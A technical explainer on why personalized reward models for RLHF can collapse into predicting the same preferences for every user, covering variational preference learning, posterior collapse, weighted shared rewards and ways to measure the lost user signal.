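# Detecting when personalized preference models ignore the user

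## Reward models that take the user as an input

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the more people would like that response. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the developers train a reward model on those comparisons, and then they train a language model to write responses that receive high rewards. The usual reward model gets no information about the user. A personalized reward model also takes a representation of the user as input, so it can score the same response high for one person and low for another.

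A reward model that takes the user as an input can collapse during training, which means it learns to predict the same preferences for every user. Collapse is easy to miss because the model still predicts choices well on average.

### Pairwise choices and the shared reward

A record of preference data holds a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the one that a person chose. Almost all reward models connect rewards to choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

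$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person picks $y_1$. It is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 69% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 0.8, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network until the choices people made get high probability. The formula uses only the gap between the rewards, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0.

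A user-blind model gives each response one reward for the whole population, even when people disagree. If one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one, the two signals cancel and both responses get about the same reward, which serves neither user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use this case to motivate their method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. If more users prefer one response, that response gets the higher reward. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that on the training pairs, the best-fitting shared reward predicts each response with a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. Suppose 70% of annotators always want the longer summary and 30% always want the shorter one, a split that Li and colleagues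 simulated. The shared model gives the longer summary a probability of 0.70. The true probability is 1 for a member of the majority and 0 for a member of the minority, so the errors are 0.30 and 0.70. They also prove that the minority's error is larger in general, and that it grows as the majority does.

A shared reward model also loses information about how strongly users feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a shared reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of usefulness from the grant information and 20 users each gain 10, the information is worth 1.2 units per user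 on average. But the chatbot learns to leave it out because it loses 80% of its comparisons, which record only which response a user prefers and not by how much.

### Four ways to represent the user

The information missing from all these cases is who made the choice. Researchers have put it back in four main forms.

The simplest way to represent the user is with an identity vector. Li and colleagues give every known user a learned vector, made of a part shared by all users plus a personal offset, and place it in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. A new user gets only the shared part, so the model can't personalize for them without further training. Li and colleagues built this into the language model, while Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same design as a reward model in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They also tried a cruder version that writes the user's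 ID into the prompt. On P-SOUPS, a dataset of simulated users who disagree about nearly every pair of responses, that version failed to learn the users' preferences, and more training data did not help.

A reward model doesn't need a fixed list of users if it can infer a latent vector, meaning one that isn't observed directly, for each user. An encoder network computes this vector from a handful of the user's past choices, and a second network, the scorer, uses it to rate responses. A new user only has to label a few pairs of responses.

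Other methods give each user a set of weights on shared reward directions:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a reward function shared by all users (one might come to track brevity, another formality), and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about it. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, while Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow any real numbers. Both learn the $\phi_k$ and the weights together from many users, then freeze the $\phi_k$ and fit only the weights for a new person. Shenfeld and colleagues do this with about ten answers. Lee and colleagues combine this form with the latent: their encoder infers a probability distribution for each user, and the weights depend on how close it is to each of $K$ reference distributions,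 one per shared reward. They represent uncertainty because each user provides so little data. In PRISM, a dataset of real people's chats with language models, people average 5.7 conversations each.

The last form is profile text in the prompt. This text may contain demographic facts or preferences that the user has stated, or a persona that a language model has written from the user's history. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses such a persona. Li and colleagues combine two forms by giving the model profile text along with the identity vector, so that people's choices can fill in what they don't say about themselves.

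### Variational Preference Learning

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, infers a latent from a user's past choices. Its design is based on the variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder has two networks, one that compresses an input into a short code and one that rebuilds the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the first network instead outputs a probability distribution over codes, and the system draws a code at random from it. A penalty keeps all the distributions near a fixed reference called the prior. In VPL, the first network compresses the user's past choices, and the second uses the resulting code, the latent, to predict which response the user prefers.

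Pets, one of the paper's datasets, illustrates the steps. It contains sentences about four kinds of animal and two simulated types of user. Both types like birds best and rabbits least, but they rank dogs and cats in opposite orders. A user who prefers cats to dogs might label three pairs, choosing the cat sentence over the dog sentence each time.

1. A pretrained language model turns every prompt-and-response text into an embedding, a vector that summarizes it.
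2. The encoder processes each labeled pair with a small network, pools the results with an attention layer, and returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every coordinate of the latent.
3. The system draws a latent $z$ from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance.
4. The scorer takes the embedding of a new response joined to $z$ and returns a reward $r(x,y,z)$. It does this for both responses in the new pair.
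5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the two rewards into a predicted choice.

The random draw belongs to training. For evaluation, the version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe!* sets the variance to zero and so uses the mean.

Encoder and scorer learn together by maximizing one objective. In the notation of Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with small changes, it reads:

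$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

$D_u$ is the set of user $u$'s labeled pairs, $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the distribution that the encoder returns for them, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is the log-probability of the user's choices given the latent. It is the only term that can favor a latent carrying information about the user, and it does so only where that information improves the prediction.

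The second is the KL term, which measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from the prior $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For each coordinate it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 2.3 when $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The term therefore penalizes an encoder for telling users apart, and the penalty is zero if the encoder returns the prior for every user. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Poddar and colleagues kept it very low in their language experiments, at 0.0001 on Pets and 0 on UltraFeedback-P, a larger dataset whose simulated users each judge by a single quality such as helpfulness or honesty.

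At $\beta = 0$ the KL term is gone, so nothing pulls the encoder toward the prior, but the scorer can still learn to ignore the latent. A definition of collapse therefore has to refer to the model's predictions, because the latent distribution may look healthy even when the scorer ignores it.

### What collapse is

A personalized reward model has collapsed if, for every prompt $x$, every pair of responses and any two users $u$ and $u'$,

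$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u').$$

Li and colleagues give nearly the same equation and call it "preference uniformity". They treat it as an assumption that developers make, usually without noticing, when they train a model that doesn't take the user as an input. In a collapsed model, training produces this uniformity even though nobody assumed it.

The definition concerns choice probabilities because rewards can mislead. Suppose the reward has the form

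$$r(x,y,u) = s(x,y) + c(x,u),$$

a score that is the same for everyone plus a constant that depends on the user and the prompt. The rewards differ from user to user. But in the gap between two responses to the same prompt the constant appears twice with opposite signs, and it cancels. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses this property in a mathematical study of personalized learning: subtracting a constant for each prompt and user changes neither the choice probabilities, nor the top-ranked response, nor the language model that results from training on the rewards with the standard penalty for drifting from its starting point.

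Conversely, if the choice probabilities are the same for all users, the reward gaps must be too, because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. The reward of each response then differs from that of a fixed reference response by the same amount for every user. Only the reference response's own reward can vary between users, and this gives a term $c(x,u)$ that does not depend on which response is being scored. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model has therefore collapsed exactly when its reward is a shared score plus a term of the form $c(x,u)$.

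Four invented users show what to look for:

| User | Reward of $y_1$ | Reward of $y_2$ | Gap | Probability of choosing $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| C | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| D | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 31% |

A and B would be far apart on a chart of average reward per user, but a model that treats everyone like A and B on every pair has collapsed. User C's probability is different, so the model has not collapsed by the strict definition, but C still gets the same winner as A and B. Only user D gets a different response. A model that only changes the size of the reward gaps between responses gives every user the same ranking, so it is no better than a collapsed model for someone who wants a different answer. This is a realistic worry, since Poddar and colleagues found that different latents gave VPL rewards on vastly different scales.

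*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), which adapts VPL to train across many users' separate data, is another near miss. Its model compares two responses labeled A and B, and the latent adds an adjustment to the score of each label. The adjustment depends on the user but not on what the responses say. A and B can receive different amounts, so the adjustment does not cancel and the probabilities vary between users. But if a user's adjustment favors B by 1.0 and the shared part prefers a response by 0.8, that response has a 45% chance of being the user's choice under label A and an 86% chance under label B. The formula can therefore express only a user's leaning toward one label, not a preference about content.

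### Three causes that look alike

When predictions never vary with the user, the trouble may lie in the data, in the encoder or in the scorer.

The data may contain no user differences to learn. Dong and colleagues measured the share of pairs in three datasets on which at least one user disagrees with the others. It was 100% in P-SOUPS, 87% in Personal-LLM (whose simulated users are existing reward models) and 49% among the five most active annotators of TL;DR, a collection of human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. Where users agree, a model is right to ignore who the user is. As expected, when Poddar and colleagues trained VPL on choices from a single simulated user type, it predicted them about as accurately as a user-blind model (77.16% against 77.04%).

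The same problem can arise less obviously when users disagree but the pairs given to the encoder don't show it. On Pets, a user who prefers birds to rabbits could be of either type. Poddar and colleagues avoided this by giving the encoder only cat-against-dog pairs, but ordinary chat logs are not restricted to such informative comparisons. The kind of disagreement also matters. Kang proves, for models with user weights on shared rewards, that the total reward a learner loses through its mistakes stays bounded only if the users' weight vectors together cover every reward direction that could change someone's best response. Without that coverage, the loss keeps growing for a broad class of learners.

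The encoder may also lose differences that are present in its input. The cat person and the dog person label their pairs in opposite ways, but the encoder gives them the same distribution over $z$. No scorer can repair this, because the information is lost before it reaches the scorer. Kim and Kim, who first reported collapse in VPL, suspect that the causes are noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing long, varied texts into one vector. Models without an encoder can have a similar problem. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that learning user weights and shared rewards at the same time can result in "trivial or uninformative user vectors". To make that less likely, they start training from a matrix factorization of the users' recorded choices.

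In the remaining case, the latents of the two types are well separated, but the scorer ignores them. Kim and Kim attribute this to the scorer already having the full text of the prompt and both responses, which is enough to predict most choices. Weighted rewards can fail in the same way. In LoRe the weights sum to one, so if all the shared rewards $\phi_k$ are identical, the weighted sum equals that reward whatever the weights are. A plot of the weights could then show clear clusters of users even though every user gets the same scores.

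A developer who has only the final predictions cannot tell these cases apart, and they need different fixes. New data from people who disagree with each other will not help if the scorer ignores the latent, and a better encoder will not help if the users all want the same thing.

### Why nobody notices, and who is harmed

In Pets, the two types of user disagree only about cats against dogs, one of six possible comparisons between animals. If the six comparisons are equally common, the two types of user equally numerous, and their choices free of error, a collapsed model gets the other five comparisons right and half of the sixth, for an accuracy of 11/12, or about 92%. (The user-blind model of Poddar and colleagues reached about 95% on the full dataset.) The training loss, the average negative log-probability of the observed choices, starts near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and falls to $\tfrac16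 \ln 2 \approx 0.12$. Personalization could reduce the loss only by that remaining 0.12. The loss curve falls smoothly and flattens out, and a developer would reasonably attribute the remainder to noisy labels, which real preference data always contain.

A personalized model that only ties its user-blind baseline would not look unusual next to published results either. Kang describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding that personalized methods win and others that user-blind baselines match or beat them.

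Collapse harms people whose preferences differ from the majority's. A collapsed model makes the same judgments as a model that never sees the user, and for a typical user those judgments are mostly right. In Personal-LLM, Dong and colleagues found that agreement with the majority vote ranged from 33% to 93% across eight simulated users. A model that reproduced the majority vote perfectly would be wrong about two times out of three for the user at 33%, which is worse than chance. Yet correcting all those errors would raise average accuracy over the eight users by only about 8 percentage points. If only one user in a hundred were like this, the gain would be less than one point.

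Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in recommender systems. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, they trained a language model to recommend beauty products, using a personalized recommender's scores as the reward. The hit rate, which is the share of users whose next item appeared in their top ten, barely moved, from 0.0851 to 0.0843. But the number of different products ranked first across 15,750 test users fell from 1,317 to 837. For users whose next item was moderately popular, the hit rate dropped by 9% to 56% across the four settings tested. The reward was still personalized. When the scoring model ranked the catalog directly, it put 3,407 different products first, so the narrowing arose in the language model trained on its scores.

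## How the user signal is lost in training

Variational autoencoders had this problem a decade before anyone reported it in reward models. In 2016 Bowman and colleagues trained some to write sentences and found that the models tended to ignore their latents, which is usually called posterior collapse. A posterior is the distribution over latents for a given input, and in a collapsed model it equals the prior for every input. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the distribution the encoder returns from the exact posterior that Bayes' rule would give under the current decoder. Collapse is complete when both equal the prior. In VPL the input is a user's set of labeled pairs, so a collapsed encoder returns the same distribution for every user.

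### How posterior collapse happens

VPL's encoder can bring the KL term to zero at any moment by ignoring its input. The other part of the objective, the log-probability of the user's choices, ought to prevent this. But a run can go wrong like this:

1. At the start the encoder's weights are random, so the latent $z$ says almost nothing about the user. The random draw adds more noise.
2. From the text of the prompt and responses alone, the scorer learns what most users prefer, which accounts for most of the early drop in the loss.
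3. Reacting to a noisy latent makes the scorer's predictions worse, so training weakens the scorer's reaction to it.
4. The encoder learns from prediction errors only through the scorer. As the scorer's reaction to $z$ fades, so does the encoder's training signal.
5. The KL term acts on the encoder directly, whatever the scorer does. With no other force left, it moves every mean to 0 and every variance to 1.

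The chain rule makes the fourth step exact. If $\psi$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\Delta r$ for the gap between the two rewards, then

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial \Delta r}\cdot\frac{\partial \Delta r}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \psi}.$$

The middle factor measures how much the scorer's output changes when the latent changes. When this factor is zero, the product is zero, no matter how badly the model predicts this user's choices.

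The end state is stable because neither network can improve alone. If the scorer ignores $z$, encoding information in $z$ adds to the training loss without improving the scores, so the best encoder returns the prior. That makes $z$ pure noise, so the best scorer ignores it. He et al. call this a local optimum. A better pair of networks may exist, but small training steps don't lead there.

Kim and Kim observed this in VPL. Early in training, the encoder's means and variances carried some signal, but then drifted to the prior's values. Throughout the run, a latent drawn at random from the prior predicted the user's choices about as well as the user's own latent did.

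### Explanations from the autoencoder literature

The oldest explanation is that the decoder is too strong. A good decoder that writes a sentence word by word can predict the next word from the previous ones, without any latent. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes how the decoder recovers the data on its own, and training then pushes the encoder toward the prior because that removes the KL penalty.

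A reward model's scorer has even less need for the latent than a model that generates text, because it receives both responses complete and predicts only a single choice between them. That choice contains at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information (one bit), far less than a whole sentence. So there is little information for the latent to supply, and the text of the responses already supplies much of it.

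Strong decoders explain why a collapsed model can be decent, but not why training misses the better solution. To investigate this, He et al. trained an autoencoder with a one-dimensional latent on artificial sequences. For 500 data points, they tracked the mean of the encoder's distribution and the mean of the exact posterior. Both means started near zero. The exact posterior means then spread out as the decoder began to use the latent, while the encoder's means stayed where they were. Finally, the exact posterior means fell back to zero too, because the encoder was too slow and the decoder stopped using the latent.

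They then changed only the training schedule, updating the encoder until it converged before each decoder update. The two means came to agree and the collapse did not happen. Since the architecture and the objective stayed the same, this is good evidence that the encoder's lag caused the collapse. But the evidence comes from autoencoders, where the encoder receives the same item that the decoder has to reconstruct. VPL's encoder has a harder task, because it receives some of a user's choices and has to extract information that helps predict a different one. It could plausibly lag even further.

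Two theoretical papers move the blame away from the KL term. In *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (the ELBO is the variational objective), Lucas and colleagues studied linear autoencoders in 2019, because mathematicians know the exact solutions there. They proved that the variational objective adds no bad local optima of its own. The poor optima where latents collapse already exist in the plain likelihood of the data. In 2021 Wang, Blei and Cunningham tied collapse to non-identifiability, which means that the data are equally probable under every value of the latent. For a reward model this is a one-line argument. Bayes' rule gives

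$$p(z \mid D_u) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{i} P(\text{choice}_i \mid z),$$

and if the scorer's probabilities don't depend on $z$, the product is a constant and the posterior is the prior. Even a perfect encoder would then return the prior for everyone. The argument describes the collapsed state very well, but it doesn't tell a developer why a particular run ended there.

VPL most resembles a conditional autoencoder, whose decoder produces an output from both the latent and some context. Zhu and colleagues used such models for dialogue, with the conversation so far as the context. In their models, the prior is also a trained network that depends on the context, so collapse can also happen when the encoder and prior converge to the same distribution, even if it isn't the standard Gaussian. They tried to keep the two apart by fixing how much each one's means varied across the data, but found that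 the KL term could still become small.

VPL's prior is the same for every prompt, but in their robot-control experiments, Poddar and colleagues let training adjust its mean and variance because this improved performance and stability. A developer checking such a model for collapse should compare the encoder's output with the learned prior rather than with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### What a latent saves and what it costs

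The following calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how large $\beta$ must be before collapse is the best solution. It assumes two equally common types of user who choose without error and disagree on a share $d$ of all pairs.

On a disputed pair, a user-blind model can do no better than assign each response a probability of ½, which gives a log loss of $\ln 2$ nats. A model that is given the user's type can have zero loss on the same pair. Using the type therefore lowers the average loss over all comparisons by $d \ln 2$, where $d$ is the fraction of comparisons that are disputed.

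Against this stands the KL term. Its average over users is never smaller than the mutual information between user and latent, and a latent that fully separates two equally common types carries $\ln 2$ nats. The cheapest possible encoder pays $\beta \ln 2$, so the net gain is at most

$$(d - \beta)\ln 2.$$

Using the latent lowers the training loss only if $\beta$ is smaller than $d$. The same condition holds when the latent reveals the type only partly, because the benefit and the penalty shrink together.

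In the Pets dataset, users disagree on one comparison in six, so the limit on $\beta$ is about 0.17. Poddar and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, about 1,700 times lower. At $\beta = 1$, the textbook value for an autoencoder, collapse would be the correct solution for every dataset in which users agree on any comparison.

That last result depends on the VPL code averaging the log-probability over a user's comparisons while subtracting the KL term once. The textbook derivation sums the log-probabilities, which raises the limit on $\beta$ to $nd$ for $n$ comparisons per user. With eight comparisons per user on Pets, the limit would be 1.33, and $\beta = 1$ would be safe. Two implementations can therefore use the same $\beta$ but differ by a factor of $n$ in how strongly they penalize the latent.

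Label noise lowers the limit. Suppose users pick the response they like less with probability $\varepsilon$. Even a model that knows the type now loses $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ nats on each disputed pair. Fully separating the types pays only if

$$\beta < d\left(1 - \frac{h(\varepsilon)}{\ln 2}\right).$$

| Share of wrong choices | Limit on $\beta$ as a share of $d$ | Limit on Pets |
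|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.089 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.005 |

(A latent that gives only a faint hint of the type can pay at a somewhat higher weight, up to $d(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.)

Noise also harms the encoder's input. If 25% of choices are wrong, a majority vote over eight disputed pairs still assigns about 7% of users to the wrong type. If the eight pairs are instead a random sample from Pets, 23% of users will have no cat-against-dog comparison. Both problems weaken the signal the encoder learns from, though neither makes collapse the best solution.

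### Collapse in Variational Preference Learning

Kim and Kim tested VPL with two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on their own versions of the UltraFeedback data. In the two-type version, simulated users judge by helpfulness or honesty. The four-type version adds users who judge by instruction-following or truthfulness. The training sets held 55,636 and 111,272 samples, each with at most eight of the user's past choices. The latent had 1,024 dimensions. Kim and Kim tried three values of $\beta$ and ran each setting with three random seeds.

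They measured collapse by active units, the share of latent dimensions whose inferred mean varies noticeably across users:

| Data | Model | $\beta = 3\times10^{-7}$ | $\beta = 3\times10^{-6}$ | $\beta = 3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 3B | 0% | 88% | 14% |
| Two types | 8B | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Four types | 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four types | 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All 18 runs on the four-type data ended with no active units, as did all six runs at the smallest $\beta$ on the two-type data.

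The KL penalty on the latent can't account for this. At the highest of these weights, a perfectly efficient encoder would offset its penalty if users disagreed on one pair in 30,000. Real encoders are less efficient. A very wasteful one that shifts the mean of all 1,024 dimensions by 1 has a KL term of 512 nats. At the highest weight, this adds 0.015 nats per comparison to the loss, which the latent offsets if users disagree on 2.2% of pairs. At the smallest weight, it adds 0.00015 nats. The weights actually applied were lower still, because Kim and Kim raised $\beta$ gradually from zero on a schedule with a period of 10,000 steps, and their runs lasted only about 1,700 steps on the two-type data and 3,500 on the four-type data.

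The two-type runs also collapsed at the smallest KL weight but not at the middle one, whereas a smaller penalty should produce less collapse if the penalty were the cause. The training process and the weak user signal are therefore likelier causes. The five steps above require only that the scorer stop reacting to the latent early in training, after which nothing counteracts even a tiny KL term.

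AdamW, the optimizer Kim and Kim used, may strengthen the effect of the KL term even when $\beta$ is tiny, though they don't discuss this. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so if a weight's only gradient comes from the KL term, that weight moves almost as fast for a tiny $\beta$ as for a large one. This wouldn't explain why the middle setting of $\beta$ did better than the smallest.

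Kim and Kim ran additional tests of two of the suspected causes, noisy feedback and sparse data, on the four-type data with the 3B model. VPL collapsed whether or not they flipped 25% of the labels, so added noise isn't necessary for collapse. When they cut each user's past choices to between two and four, the share of active units rose from zero to 31%, so sparse data, at least in this sense, did not make the encoder's output more uniform.

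Those extra active units did not improve accuracy. With few past choices, VPL scored 56.92%, against 56.94% for a user-blind model. The same thing happened in the apparently healthy runs on the two-type data. At the middle $\beta$, with around 90% of units active, VPL scored 62.37% with the smaller model and 62.66% with the larger, against 62.25% and 62.59% for the user-blind models. These differences are within the variation between seeds. The encoder's output varied from user to user, but either the scorer did not use it or it varied with something other than taste. The second is quite possible, since users also differ in which past choices the encoder receives. In Kim and Kim's plot of the latents for this dataset, the two types formed a single mixed cloud.

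Model size doesn't predict the outcome either. On Pets, the 8B model collapsed and the 3B model did not. Reversing all of a user's choices flipped the sign of the 3B model's inferred mean but left the 8B model's unchanged. But on the two-type data at the highest $\beta$, the smaller model lost most of its units. VPL with the 8B model scored 75.33% on Pets, well below the 99.67% of the 3B version but well above the 60.74% of a user-blind 8B model. If the runs behind that score collapsed like the one in the plot, the latent can't be the source of the advantage over the user-blind model.

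Poddar and colleagues had reported very different numbers. On their two-type UltraFeedback data, VPL reached 74.75% with GPT-2 and 76.41% with Llama-2-7B, while user-blind models stayed near 50%. Several differences between the studies could matter:

- Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the two types disagree, about 4,000 of them, each labeled by both types. No shared ranking can be right about more than half of such labels. Kim and Kim's user-blind models reached 62%, so their data must include many comparisons that a shared ranking gets right, and the latent had less to add.
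- Their $\beta$ of 0 on this data rules out the fifth step of the collapse, and Kim and Kim did not test that value.
- They repeated each training comparison four or eight times with different samples of the same user's past choices, and they call this augmentation essential to learning an effective encoder.

The last point suggests that the encoder was fragile even in the experiments where it worked. In the robot-control tasks, however, Poddar and colleagues used large weights, moving $\beta$ between 0 and 1 several times during a run, and VPL still learned the different users' goals. Those scorers took a few coordinates as input instead of long texts, and the users wanted clearly different things, such as a bowl in the kitchen or on the desk.

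### Trouble with VPL in other hands

In a student project at the University of Hong Kong, *Personalization of Large Language Models for Diverse User Preferences*, Liu (2025) came across the instability before Kim and Kim's paper appeared. Liu trained VPL with GPT-2 on two simulated users, one who cares only about helpfulness and one who cares only about honesty, with 30,896 comparisons each. Of three runs that differed only in the random seed, two never exceeded 50% accuracy. The three runs averaged 57.4%, so the third must have scored at least 72%. A user-blind model scored 47.3%. More sets of runs with the same settings gave similar results.

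In the failed runs, whenever accuracy rose for one user, it fell for the other. Liu interpreted this as a conflict between the two users' training signals, but a model that ignores the user would also show this pattern on pairs the users disagree on, because any change that helps one user hurts the other. Liu applied two standard methods for reconciling conflicting gradients, and training still failed. Liu also tried a loss term meant to push different users' latents apart, but it moved them only slightly, and that run failed too. Training succeeded in all six runs that concentrated on one user at a time.

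Liu attributes the problem to a deadlock between the encoder and the scorer. An untrained encoder produces latents that the scorer can't distinguish, so the scorer is trained on contradictory preferences about the same responses and can't provide a useful training signal to the encoder. Concentrating on one user removes most of the contradiction until the scorer has learned something. This explanation fits the account of He and colleagues, in which the encoder falls behind at the start. It doesn't require a KL term, and Liu considered a $\beta$ of zero or nearly zero sufficient. One successful run also supports it, since the two users' latents separated into clusters while the loss dropped sharply.

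*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) is a second report of posterior collapse, this time in VPL trained on simulated robots. The encoder began to output NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation breaks down. This is a numerical failure, whereas a collapsed encoder outputs valid numbers that are the same for everyone, so the report is weaker evidence of collapse than it sounds. Giving the encoder fewer labeled pairs often made training more stable.

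Their accuracy tables are better evidence of collapse than the crashes are. VPL scored 1 to 4 points below a single shared reward model on five of six sets of robot tasks, and 0.4 points above it on the sixth. In the sixth set, one user wants a robot arm to operate the microwave and the other wants it to move the kettle. VPL averaged 63.2% for the first user and 37.6% for the second, with a standard deviation of about 39 points across five seeds for each. But its average over both users was 50.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

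A model that distinguishes the users is unlikely to produce such numbers. If two users disagree on every test pair and a model gives both the same ranking, it is right for exactly one of them on each pair, so their average accuracy is 50% in every run. Kalra and colleagues' runs fit this pattern. Each seems to have settled on roughly one ranking for both users, and which user's preferences it matched seems to have been due to chance.

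### Collapse without a KL term

Models that give each user a set of weights on shared rewards have no encoder or KL term, but they can also lose the user signal. LoRe's weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so with a single shared reward every user's weight is 1 and the model is user-blind. Adding shared rewards helps only if they rank some responses differently. If every $\phi_k$ scores $y_1$ above $y_2$, so does every weighted average of them, and the model ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ for every user.

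*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026) measured the effect on artificial users, at least two of whom disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the distinct response pairs. With one shared reward, LoRe scored 50.9%, which is about chance. A version that allows negative weights scored 89.0% with one shared reward, because it can give a negative weight to a user who dislikes what others like. LoRe scored 88.8% with two shared rewards, because it could then learn a reward and its opposite and mix them to favor either one.

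A penalty can also remove the user signal, though more gradually than the constraint does. LoRe's training can include a term that pulls the shared rewards $\phi_k$ toward an existing reward model that ignores the user. If that term is strong enough, the $\phi_k$ become nearly identical, and the users' weights have almost no effect.

Other methods penalize the personal part directly. Suppose a shared reward prefers $y_2$ by 0.8 on a certain kind of pair, and one user always chooses $y_1$. The model may add a personal adjustment $t$ in favor of $y_1$, at a cost of $\lambda t^2$, so it maximizes

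$$\log \sigma(t - 0.8) - \lambda t^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best adjustment is about 1.58, which raises the user's probability of choosing $y_1$ from 31% to 69%, so the model picks the right winner. With $\lambda = 1$, the best adjustment is only 0.31, which raises the probability to 38%, so the model still recommends $y_2$ to a user who has never chosen it. Squared penalties like this one shrink the personal part without removing it, so the probabilities still differ slightly between users, but the model picks the same winner for all of them.

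A flaw in the data can also make the user irrelevant to a model's predictions. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected text reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell the two responses apart by the brackets alone. All the shared rewards converged on that feature, and held-out accuracy was about 98% because the test pairs had the same flaw. After the correction, accuracy fell to about 59% and the shared rewards no longer collapsed onto one direction. This is an extreme case of the strong-decoder problem, because the text alone revealed the answer and left nothing for the user's weights to explain.

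A developer who finds that personal terms have no effect can test whether a penalty is responsible by removing it. Eldagla and colleagues did this with their own model on Community Alignment, a large collection of preferences from people in five countries. The personal terms did not improve held-out accuracy at any of the nine penalty strengths they tried, including zero, so the penalty was not the cause in that case.

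## Measurements on the user representation

Collapse is easiest to look for in the encoder's output. A developer can run every user's past choices through the encoder and compare the resulting means and variances without scoring any responses. These measurements can show that the encoder has lost the differences between users, but not whether the scorer uses the differences that remain.

### The KL term

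Training already computes the KL term, so checking it requires no extra computation. *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (Menon, Blei and Vondrick, 2022) calls it a common indicator of posterior collapse, because a value at or near zero suggests that the encoder returns the prior for every input. Averaging the contribution of latent dimension $j$ over users gives a value $\mathrm{KL}_j$ for that dimension.

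Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context*, computed the KL per latent dimension for four image models of about the same size. As the number of latent dimensions rose from 490 to 1,225, the average KL per dimension fell from 0.047 to 0.018 nats. Multiplying these averages by the number of dimensions gives nearly the same total for the smallest latent space (about 23 nats) and the largest (about 22), so the lower average does not by itself indicate worse collapse. Because the average depends partly on how many dimensions the designer provided, it is safer to look at the whole spread of values. In these models, close to 60% of the dimensions had a KL of almost zero.

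A total KL near zero is strong evidence of collapse, because a latent that follows the prior for every user can't distinguish between users. A large total is much weaker evidence against it, because the KL term compares each user with the prior, not with other users. Suppose an encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for every user. Each dimension then has a KL of 1.81 nats, which adds up to about 1,850 nats over 1,024 dimensions, though the latent carries no information about the user. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) makes the general point that the variance terms can keep the KL large when the mean barely varies.

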